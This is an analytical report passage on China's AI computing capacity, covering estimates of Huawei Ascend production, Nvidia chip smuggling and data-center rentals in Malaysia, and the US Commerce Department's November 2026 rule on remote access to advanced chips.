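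McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reached a similar result. In his median case, Huawei produces less than 3% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 1% in 2027. Under assumptions he considered very aggressive, including 800,000 Ascends in 2025 and two million in 2026, Huawei produces 5% as much as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. His aggressive figure for 2025 is now Epoch AI's central estimate, so his median case looks too low.

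These estimates aren't independent. Epoch AI relies on SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published Patel and colleagues' report, for its 910C figure for 2025 and its forecast of Chinese memory production. The US Commerce Department put China's 2025 output at 200,000 chips, though it may have counted only those made entirely in China. A revenue check is also inconclusive. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, which would be only $8,000 per chip if it sold 1.5 million. Epoch AI assumes about $20,000 for a 950DT. The 950PR could be much cheaper, or Huawei may be selling fewer chips than Epoch AI thinks.

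### The case for faster Chinese growth

At least one forecast of Huawei's output has been too low. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected it to make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026, because Chinese HBM would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000. Their memory estimate was close to Epoch AI's later figure of 240,000 chips. But they had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, and Huawei then designed the 950PR around it.

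China may also have plenty of factory capacity for the dies. Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could make more than five million 910Cs in 2026 if memory were not a constraint. Tom's Hardware reports that new factories may eventually produce more than SMIC's comparable lines. But any increase will take time to show up in chip counts, because SMIC needs about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend, while TSMC needs about three for similar chips.

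Forecasts of Huawei's output therefore depend mainly on how quickly China can make HBM. Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would reach about one million H100e a year in 2028. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, with a much larger Chinese memory industry, it would reach 12 to 18 million. Even 18 million would be only 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

Export controls probably increased demand for Chinese chips, but they also cut off the memory and manufacturing equipment needed to make them. Some people think the controls are speeding up the growth in Chinese chip production. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* points out that production has accelerated as the controls have tightened, and that Chinese companies have begun to run models, and train some, on domestic chips. A Huawei executive has gone further and claimed that Chinese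 chip companies have largely overcome the controls, which is hard to reconcile with Huawei's continued use of stockpiled foreign HBM. McGuire and Patel and colleagues also have a stake in the argument, since they cite Huawei's low output as evidence that the controls work.

A small share of Nvidia's output can still be a lot of computing power. On paper, Huawei's production for 2026 equals almost ten clusters the size of ByteDance's in Malaysia. If Chinese developers could use enough of these chips together, they could do very large training runs, so a 25-fold gap in production doesn't imply a similar gap in the capability of the best models.

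### Where rated performance misleads

A chip's rating may overstate the work it can do. The 910C has 80% of the H100's rated speed, but McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers found it performed only 60% as well. At 60%, the 430,000 910Cs in the table would be worth 258,000 H100e rather than 344,000. The gap can be wider in training. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascends but couldn't complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, so it went back to Nvidia.

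The two versions of the Ascend 950 also count equally in H100e because they have the same processor. But the 950DT can read its memory at 4 terabytes per second, and the 950PR at 1.6. This difference matters more when a model is writing an answer than when it is processing a prompt, because the chip has to read much of the model from memory again for each new word. Half of the Ascends that Epoch AI expects in 2026 are 950PRs.

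For other uses, the rating can make Huawei look worse than it is. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would produce about 1% as much rated computing power as Nvidia in 2028, but 3.2% as much memory bandwidth. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* similarly describes Nvidia's advantage as greatest in training and Huawei as more competitive in work limited by memory speed.

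Sales records don't show performance gains from software, which can matter as much as the chip. Epoch AI cites tests in which the same Nvidia hardware produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports a hundredfold improvement in performance within 26 days as engineers tuned software for a newly released model.

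Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, introduced in November 2026, accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed. It is the basis for the estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while rated computing power grew 2.6 times. Each H100e of computing power could therefore support about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. An analyst who estimated the capacity to run agents from rated computing power would have missed more than half of its growth.

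## Estimating smuggled chips

Nvidia's sales figures already include smuggled chips, because smugglers get them from Nvidia's customers or from companies further down the supply chain. An estimate of smuggling therefore changes which country an analyst assigns the chips to, but not the world total. Nobody keeps a record of smuggled chips, so analysts have to work from the cases that are discovered and guess how many chips they are missing.

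The most detailed public estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Every smuggled chip is diverted from the legal supply chain and then resold in China, so Epoch AI estimated the flow separately from cases of diversion outside China and from the resale market inside it, then combined the results.

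### Scaling up from known cases

The diversion model starts with a list of alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, taken from indictments and news investigations. Epoch AI leaves out attempts known to have failed, which can be large. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes a US case against three people who allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million in 2023. A company's compliance checks stopped the sale, but an analyst adding up dollar figures from headlines could easily count it as smuggled.

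The list comes to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI lowers this figure because some allegations may be wrong and some chips may never have reached China. It then raises it to account for schemes that nobody has found. In simplified form:

smuggled total = alleged amount × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

Two cases, involving the American server maker Supermicro and the cloud company Megaspeed, make up 89% of the list. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the alleged Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of the chips that Megaspeed seems to be missing. Taking the midpoints cuts the list to about 191,000 H100e. Epoch AI also assumes that reports of smuggling are about 80% accurate, which leaves 153,000. The rest depends on the detection rate:

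| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled |
|---|---|
| 80% | 191,000 H100e |
| 60% | 255,000 H100e |
| 25% | 612,000 H100e |
| 10% | 1.53 million H100e |

The same evidence gives totals that differ by a factor of eight. This shortcut comes close to Epoch AI's full model, which repeatedly draws random values for each uncertain input and has a median of 530,000 H100e and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, for which Epoch AI's median is about 25%. Its range for that rate is 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a note.

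Nobody has measured what share of chip smuggling is detected. Epoch AI based its guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion, which it puts at 25%, and corporate fraud, at 33%. It argues that detecting chip smuggling is easier than intercepting it, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also uncover earlier shipments. That is reasonable, but a lawyer told Gerut that most investigations take years. The list of cases from 2025 will probably grow, so the share detected by April 2026 may be much lower than the share investigators eventually find.

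Using one detection rate for every case is also questionable, since large schemes are probably easier to find than small ones. If investigators had found 80% of the smuggling done by very large schemes and 10% of the rest, the total would be about 400,000 H100e rather than 612,000. But one undiscovered scheme as big as the alleged Supermicro one could add more than 100,000.

### Supermicro and Megaspeed

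In March 2026, US prosecutors announced the arrest of Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, on charges of sending $2.5 billion of servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. He has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors did not name Supermicro in the case. Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s. If each B200 counts as 2.53 H100e and each of the other chips counts as one, the total is 141,000 H100e.

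The indictment specifically traces only $510 million of servers to China, all in April and May 2025. At the same average price, those servers would amount to 29,000 H100e. But prosecutors also allege that the sham company could not store or use as many servers as it was buying, and that most of them went on to China. Epoch AI relies on this broader allegation to assume that at least half of the servers reached China.

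The Megaspeed figure comes from comparing imports with an inventory. According to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI cites, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia catalogued servers containing the equivalent of about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 would equal about 111,000 H100e if 80% were B200s, as Epoch AI assumes.

Chips missing from an inventory are not necessarily in China. They could have been in transit, in storage or at a site that Nvidia didn't visit, or Megaspeed could have sold them lawfully. An investigator could test these explanations by matching the serial numbers of the imported chips with those in the racks, then asking for sales and shipping records for the rest.

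Outsiders have only conflicting statements about the inspections. Megaspeed says in NDTV Profit's *Megaspeed Responds As Illegal Operations Allegations Surface Over Ex-Executive's Nvidia Ties* that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia all inspected it and found no evidence of illegal transfers. But Nvidia's Jensen Huang told a Senate committee in December 2026 that his company's general counsel had stopped sales to Megaspeed because some shipment inspections were obstructed, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Clean results from the completed inspections are less reassuring if others could not go ahead.

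BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to its blacklist, the Entity List, in November 2026, citing a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion (Eastland and Diaz, *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*). That standard is much lower than proof, and BIS's stated reason includes no number of chips, so the listing does little to narrow Epoch AI's range of zero to 50,000. Megaspeed's earlier absence from the list was also weak evidence, because BIS had not added any company since October 2025 (The Korea Times, *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026).

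Nvidia's account of smuggling has changed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says ‘There’s no evidence’* (2025) reports that Huang said in May 2025 there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. He pointed out that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons and is easy to keep track of. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* recounts that he said again in November 2025 that Nvidia had found no diversion, even though its general counsel had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list that June. At the December 2026 hearing, he conceded that smugglers had brought computers with Nvidia chips into China, but he denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted any and said it had found no proof against Megaspeed.

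Nvidia's failure to find diversion would be stronger evidence against it if the company had a strong reason to look. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) argues that US law encourages exporters to do only the minimum. An exporter faces criminal penalties only for willful violations, and BIS has reportedly been reluctant to impose civil penalties on companies that didn't know about a violation.

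### Counting sellers in China

Epoch AI's resale model multiplies the number of vendors selling smuggled chips in China by the number of chips each one sells. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so vendors can advertise and journalists can find them. In 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell restricted chips.

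For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that there are 38 to 150 vendors and, for most of the period, that each sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Typical values would be about 75 vendors selling 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips in total. Epoch AI thinks that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through these vendors and that buyers arrange the rest themselves, which raises the total to about 146,000. The average should be higher than this because a few vendors sell far more than a typical one.

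Vendors would sell fewer than 8,000 chips a year if every input were at the bottom of its range and 1.8 million if every input were at the top. Neither extreme is realistic, since 150 vendors are unlikely to all be as large as the biggest. But their sales aren't independent, because a new export rule or a shortage affects the whole market. Epoch AI therefore gives each vendor its own random sales volume and adds a shared factor for good and bad years.

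It also raises the ceiling to 40,000 chips a year per vendor for April to July 2025, when Nvidia could not sell the H20 in China without a licence. The Financial Times reported more than $1 billion of smuggled chips in this period, almost $400 million of it through a single seller.

A count of vendors can include the same chips more than once, for example when one broker sells to another, and so can a count of online listings. Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Where sellers gave stock figures, the average was about 1,200 chips for listings of servers and 400 for listings of separate cards, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. Grunewald and Fist call these data patchy and probably unreliable. Several sellers may have listed the same servers, and some may have listed servers they would order only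 after finding a buyer. Stock is also a poor guide to annual sales, because sellers who replaced their stock four times a year would sell four times as many chips as they held at any one time.

Prices give a rough check on the scale of smuggling. In one case on Epoch AI's list, a broker sold 4,800 chips for $230 million, 28% more than the $180 million they would have cost from the manufacturer. The markup in another case was about 106%. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips were generally not much more expensive than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks. Prices would probably have been much higher if only a few thousand chips a year were getting through. But a modest markup doesn't show whether the number was 100,000 or 400,000.

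### Why the estimates agree

The resale model gives a median of about 700,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combines it with the diversion model by drawing a random result from each and averaging the two, giving more weight to diversion. This makes extreme results rarer, because a very low figure from one model is usually averaged with a more ordinary one from the other. The combined range therefore starts at 290,000, above the bottom of either model's range.

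This narrowing is justified only if the two models' errors are largely independent. Five of the cases appear in the evidence for both models, and Epoch AI can't tell how many of the chips in the Financial Times' report came from the alleged Supermicro scheme. A more cautious range would run from 180,000, the low end of the diversion model's estimate, to 2.3 million, the high end of the resale model's.

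Two earlier estimates look similar. Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, extended their work to 2025. Epoch AI converted both into H100e:

| Period | Earlier estimate (90% range) | Epoch AI (90% range) |
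|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
| Both years | Combined: 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

The medians for the two years don't add up exactly to the combined medians, which is normal for ranges this lopsided. Epoch AI's figures are about 50% higher than ChinaTalk's in each year, but its chip counts are only 24% to 30% higher. The rest of the difference comes from the assumed mix of chips. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes about half were Blackwells, while ChinaTalk assumes more of the weaker H100s.

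These estimates share methods and sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI's resale model uses the CNAS method and similar numbers for vendors and sales. If CNAS overcounted vendors, the error would affect all three estimates. They also draw on many of the same news investigations. The main new evidence in Epoch AI's report is its list of diversion cases, which depends heavily on the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases.

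Epoch AI also publishes quarterly figures, but these can't show when smuggling rose or fell within 2024. Epoch split the year's total across quarters according to how many H100s Nvidia had made one quarter earlier, so any trend within the year comes from Nvidia's production.

### Malaysian exports that only China recorded

Researchers can estimate smuggling from trade statistics without guessing how many schemes investigators have missed. Juniewicz did this in September 2026 by comparing Chinese and Malaysian records of server shipments from Malaysia to China. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of imports, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports.

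Smuggling could produce this pattern because Malaysian exporters need to hide restricted chips from officials who might stop them, while buyers in China can legally resell the chips and so have less reason to hide them from Chinese customs. If smugglers lied to both governments, the servers would be missing from both sets of records and the comparison would not reveal them.

If all of the missing $3.2 billion was AI hardware, it would buy 128,000 H100e at $25,000 each or 181,000 at $17,700. If the values declared in China also included a 50% smuggler's markup, those figures would fall to 85,000 and 121,000. They can't be added to Epoch AI's 660,000, because the missing exports may include chips from cases already on its list.

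An article from CFR, the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that a persistent gap between two countries' records is direct evidence that one side is misreporting. But there are several innocent explanations to rule out first:

- Freight and insurance: import values usually include these costs, while export values don't. This would normally add a few percent, and the Chinese figure is more than six times the Malaysian one.
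- Timing: servers that leave Malaysia in December may reach China in January. An analyst can shift one country's records by a month or two and see whether the gap closes.
- Indirect routes: Malaysia may record a server as an export to Hong Kong, while China records it as an import from Malaysia, where it was made. As CFR notes, trade through Hong Kong has long pushed US records of imports from China above China's own figures for exports. Adding Malaysia's server exports to Hong Kong and Singapore would show how much of the gap this could explain.
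- Product codes: Malaysian exporters may declare as parts what Chinese importers declare as servers. Adding together the related codes on both sides would reveal this, as it did for Taiwan and the United States.
- Poor records: Malaysia may simply undercount its server exports. If so, there should be similar gaps in its trade with countries that can buy the chips freely, such as Japan and South Korea.

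Differences in routes and codes can also be signs of smuggling. In October 2026, Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport seized 30 servers that had arrived from one Asian country and were about to leave for another country. The paperwork described them as electric components, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* reports that officers found 72 servers declared as computer components there in June. An analyst who added the codes together and saw the gap disappear might wrongly conclude that the trade was harmless.

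The average price per item can help distinguish false labels from honest differences in classification. The servers seized in October were worth about $400,000 each, far more than most computer parts. If Malaysian records showed exports of "components" at that price, false labels would be the better explanation. Price would also help separate AI servers from ordinary ones, which Malaysian companies can legally sell to China.

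### Small cases and small buyers

Some smuggled chips appear in public records. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and Asian trade data. It found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.

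The average shipment was worth $268,000, about the price of one server with eight leading chips. At $25,000 per H100e, all 50 shipments come to roughly 540 H100e, less than a thousandth of Epoch AI's median. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem, because it counted only chips that documents explicitly mentioned. The study is good evidence that chips reach China by these routes, but it can't show whether the total was closer to 290,000 H100e or 1.6 million.

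Seizures are also small. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports that more than $25 million of seized goods, across at least five cases, have been linked to the network that Malaysian officials suspect of sending the servers through Kuala Lumpur. That amount is less than 1% of the gap between the Malaysian and Chinese records for 2024 and 2025.

How smuggled chips can be used depends partly on how many each buyer gets. One vendor told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. A company running 300 H100s for 30 days at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed could do a training run of about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. That is less than a hundredth of the 16-bit run that ByteDance could do in 100 days with 30% of its reported Malaysian cluster. One of the larger orders on Epoch AI's list, for 2,400 H100s, came from an electrical appliance company.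 If most smuggled chips went to buyers like these, the chips would add much more to China's capacity for running models than to its largest training runs. The alleged Supermicro scheme involved enough chips to supply a leading developer if that developer received a large share of them.

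## Finding out who rents the chips

A Chinese developer that rents chips in Malaysia doesn't need to smuggle anything. The chips stay in a Malaysian data center, the developer sends its data there, and the finished model comes back as a file, so customs officers see none of it. Smuggling can leave a gap between two countries' trade records or a shortfall in an inventory, but rented chips stay where they are recorded as being. Rented computing power is therefore the weakest point in the public evidence about who uses AI chips.

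### What the trade statistics show

Governments record payments for services between countries in their balance-of-payments statistics. The International Monetary Fund's rules put cloud computing under "computer services", along with software and IT consulting. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes a separate line for cloud computing and data storage, but it combines AI chip rental with web hosting and backups.

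Suppose a country reports $1 billion of cloud exports. At an assumed price of $2 per hour for an H100, that would pay for 57,000 of them running all year. If only a tenth of the money was for AI chips, it would pay for 5,700. An analyst can't choose between these figures using the statistics, because they don't report chip models or hours. They also don't show whether customers were training models or running them.

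The countries in the statistics can also be misleading, because statisticians classify a payment by where the two parties are resident. Suppose a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary pays a Singapore cloud company $100 million for the use of chips in Malaysia. Both are residents of Singapore, so the payment doesn't count as international trade. If the cloud company then pays its Malaysian subsidiary $80 million to run the site, Malaysia records $80 million of exports to Singapore. Neither payment is recorded as trade with China, even though a Chinese company uses all the chips.

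American cloud companies often sell through foreign subsidiaries too. When a foreign subsidiary of Amazon sells to a customer in its own country, the sale doesn't count as a US export. Governments record it in separate statistics on foreign affiliates' sales, which they publish later and usually by broad industry. An analyst needs both sets of figures to work out American cloud companies' total foreign sales, and neither set identifies the customer's parent company.

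### Catalogues, contracts, power and prices

Cloud companies publish lists of their regions (the places where customers can rent computing power) and the chips they offer in each. Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu used these lists in *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), part of Oxford research mapping where AI chips can be rented. They looked at the country where the chips are and the nationalities of the cloud company and the chip designer. A region could therefore count as Malaysian by location but American by cloud company and chip designer.

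Cloud providers' public catalogues are good evidence of which countries have AI chips for public rental and whose laws apply to them. They can't show how many chips there are, since a region with 100 H100s can have the same entry as one with 50,000. They also leave out chips that a provider reserves for one customer. For example, ByteDance's reported 36,000-chip cluster in Malaysia would not appear in a public catalogue if Aolani, the company due to operate it, never offered the chips to anyone else.

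Contracts and company accounts are better sources on these large private deals. A US-listed company that rents out chips must disclose when a single customer provides at least 10% of its revenue, but it doesn't have to name the customer. Lease commitments and prepayments can also indicate the size of a deal before the chips are running. An Alibaba subsidiary reportedly prepaid $4.2 billion for computing capacity in Southeast Asia. At $2 per H100 per hour, that would buy 2.1 billion hours, or about 80,000 H100s for three years. At $3, it would buy about 53,000. The true number could be higher if the prepayment covered only part of the bill, or lower if it also paid for buildings and networking.

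This conversion requires rental prices, but prices alone reveal little about the number of chips. Prices can fall because customers want less computing, in which case fewer chips are busy, or because suppliers have installed more, in which case more chips are busy. Advertised prices may also be well above what a customer pays under a three-year contract.

Electricity use shows whether a data center is operating, which import records can't show. Suppose an H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, and a newer Blackwell chip needs 2 kilowatts. A site drawing 100 megawatts could then run about 71,000 H100s or 50,000 Blackwells. At 2.53 H100e each, the Blackwells would provide about 126,000 H100e, so the same electricity use is consistent with quite different amounts of computing power. The range widens if some servers have no AI chips or the chips are often idle.

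The companies renting out the chips have much better information. A cloud provider knows which chips a customer used and for how many hours, and it can often distinguish a long training run from the irregular traffic of a chatbot. But it may not know who ultimately controls the customer. In colocation, where a data center supplies space and power for other companies' machines, the landlord may not even know who those companies' customers are. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a data center belonging to the Malaysian group YTL. YTL could tell from its electricity records that the machines were on, but not that Alibaba was using them.

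The US government has tried before to make providers identify their customers. In January 2024, BIS proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identities of foreign customers and to report those training large models that could be used in cyberattacks. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the AI reporting requirement. In January 2026, BIS published a rule with a narrower requirement, which allowed some chip exports to China on condition that the recipients screened their customers to prevent unauthorized remote access.

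### Chinese developers in foreign data centers

The best-known report of Chinese developers training models abroad is a Wall Street Journal story, which Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025) recounts. According to the story, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centers and take the models home. Carrying the data by hand would have avoided sending it over a network, where someone might have noticed the traffic. The trained models would have been even easier to carry, since a model with 100 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket drive.

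Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken the law. It added that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods in Malaysia at the time and that data centers could make their own commercial decisions, though circumventing export controls was illegal. The story is good evidence of how such an arrangement can work, but a single trip can't show how common such arrangements are.

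The largest deals are better evidence of scale. ByteDance's reported cluster and Alibaba's prepayments each point to tens of thousands of H100e. A limit that Nvidia reportedly set also suggests that Chinese customers were important to some cloud companies. According to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its cloud partners to limit Chinese customers to 49% of new business. Nvidia would have had little reason to set that limit if Chinese customers were nowhere near it. But the limit is a maximum and applies only to new business, so multiplying all the chips in Southeast Asia by 49% would give a very poor estimate of Chinese use.

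A total for Malaysia would require customer records that the government doesn't have. In November 2026, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data center operators had not yet given his ministry details of their customers based in China. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, said the scale of the country's exposure to the new US rule was hard to estimate. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts data center investment in Malaysia at nearly $100 billion since 2021, but that figure can't replace customer records because it includes data centers for every kind of customer.

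An analyst can still set a minimum for the number of chips that Chinese companies rent by adding up reported deals, counting each one only once. The maximum is the number of suitable chips in the countries where these companies rent, minus those known to be used by someone else. In Malaysia the two numbers are far apart, and most of the information that would narrow the gap is in private contracts.

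### The rule of November 2026

BIS tried to restrict this trade with an interim final rule, a type of rule that takes effect before the agency finishes considering public comments. The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In its announcement, BIS (2026) said the rule would stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

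The main provision, section 744.24, requires a licence to export or transfer advanced AI chips when the seller knows that they will go to a data center that gives certain foreign companies access to more than 12 million TPP. These companies have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The requirement applies wherever outside the United States the data center is. BIS will decide each licence application individually.

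The National Law Review (2026) works out how much hardware this allows. For H100s, the limit is 757, since one more takes the total just over 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA (2026) cites TechCrunch's rounder figure of about 750. Newer chips reach the threshold in smaller numbers:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
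| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB200 rack with 72 chips | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| GB300 rack with 72 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This is a low threshold for a company training frontier models. A developer running 757 H100s for 100 days at 35% of their peak 16-bit speed could do a training run of about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less than 3% of what ByteDance could do in the same time, at the same efficiency, with 30% of its reported Malaysian cluster. The whole cluster is more than a hundred times the threshold. The threshold is less than half of the 26.9 million TPP that the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer buy in a year without a licence.

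Splitting the chips between buildings doesn't avoid the limit if the buildings are "linked data centers". Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes these as sites connected by a network so that they can share resources and workloads as a single whole. A provider that rents 400 H100s to Chinese companies at each of two linked sites is over the threshold with 800. But a Chinese developer could rent 400 from each of two unrelated providers, and both providers might be under the threshold. This arrangement would be awkward for one large training run but practical for answering users' requests. BIS may have to decide whether software that spreads those requests between providers makes their sites "linked".

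A company selling chips to a data center must obtain the data center's checks on its own customers, including whether anyone based in China or another listed country owns or controls any of them. If the data center does not provide enough information, BIS will presume that the seller knew about the prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt first. The rule also covers indirect access. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a licence may be needed if a customer from another country uses the data center to train models for a Chinese company or to supply models to one.

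The requirement can also apply after a chip is delivered. If a Malaysian data center first serves only Japanese companies and later rents 1,000 H100s to Chinese ones, BIS treats the change as a transfer within Malaysia, which needs BIS's permission. Jones Day notes that sellers who don't need a licence must warn their customers about this. Data centers that were already providing a lot of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. If they don't, they may face future export restrictions. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't define the "significant volume" that triggers this deadline, though anything above 12 million TPP presumably counts.

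BIS exempts computing used only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, as long as the seller reports the arrangement. The exemption doesn't cover systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software. ByteDance might want to use the exemption, because TikTok relies heavily on recommendations. Enforcing it would be difficult, since the same chips can rank videos one week and train a language model the next. BIS would need usage records from the data center to check what the chips were used for.

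A separate provision requires a licence for sending these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or moving them within those countries, whatever the chips are for. BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. The requirement excludes buyers with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent if the seller files monthly reports. But this exclusion doesn't apply to section 744.24, so an American cloud company in Malaysia still can't give Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP without a licence.

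The biggest gap in the rule may be inside the United States. A chip installed in Texas has never been exported, so section 744.24 doesn't cover a Chinese company renting it over the internet. In 2024, BIS proposed customer checks that would have covered such rentals.

### The new records and who will see them

The monthly reports will be far more precise than customs records. They must list the product name, TPP, quantity, transaction date, final destination, and the companies involved and their ultimate parents, according to another article in the National Law Review (2026). If a server maker sends 500 B200s to an American cloud company in Malaysia, BIS will be able to record 18 million TPP without estimating it from a dollar value.

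However, these reports cover only American-owned buyers in the five countries, and they count chips delivered rather than hours rented. A report could show that an American cloud company has 500 B200s in Malaysia without showing that it rents 300 of them to a Chinese customer. Licence applications should fill some of this gap, because BIS will need to know about the customer to judge the request. BIS will also get filings for recommender systems. Sellers and data centers will keep the customer checks and may have to give them to BIS on request.

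Outside analysts will see little of this, because US law generally keeps export licensing information confidential. They may learn about individual cases from court documents, blacklists or companies warning their investors about a licence refusal. BIS could help considerably by publishing quarterly totals of TPP by country and by the nationality of the user's parent, without naming any customers.

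The records may also miss the users who most want to hide, because a data center that wants a Chinese customer's business may accept a shell company's paperwork. If reported Chinese use fell after February 2027, an analyst would have to find out whether Chinese companies were renting less or had moved to other countries, smaller unlinked sites or intermediaries.

### The dispute over BIS's authority

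BIS used to take a different view of renting. In 2009, and again in 2014, it advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing power over a network, because the provider sends the customer no hardware, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over remote access. Congress has not passed it. Critics can reasonably ask why BIS wanted a new law if it already had this power.

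BIS's best answer is that the rule regulates chips. Export rules have long restricted sales of goods that the seller knows are going to a prohibited use, and running a data center for Chinese companies can be defined as such a use. This argument is fairly strong for new sales but weaker for a data center operator that bought its chips lawfully years ago and only wants to keep serving the same customer, since no chips move and their use doesn't change. WilmerHale notes that BIS doesn't identify which existing prohibition the 90-day licences would lift.

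BIS also claims that some of this renting was already illegal. A 2023 rule restricted exports of chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, and BIS now says the rule always covered chips exported to a data center where a Chinese company remotely used more than 50% of the computing power. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable.

The 50% test and the 12 million TPP threshold can give different results. If one Chinese company uses 600 of a data center's 1,000 H100s, its 9.5 million TPP is below the new threshold, but it uses 60% of the total, so the older rule applies, on BIS's reading. If it uses 4,900 of 10,000, its share is below 50%, but its TPP is more than six times the new threshold. Nvidia's reported 49% limit would have kept its partners just within the 50% test but done very little to keep them below the TPP threshold.

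BIS wants companies that broke the 2023 rule to report themselves. If many did, BIS would get a partial history of Chinese companies' chip rentals over the past three years. But a company that relied on BIS's earlier advice has good reason not to report itself, because it would be conceding that BIS's new reading of the rule is correct.

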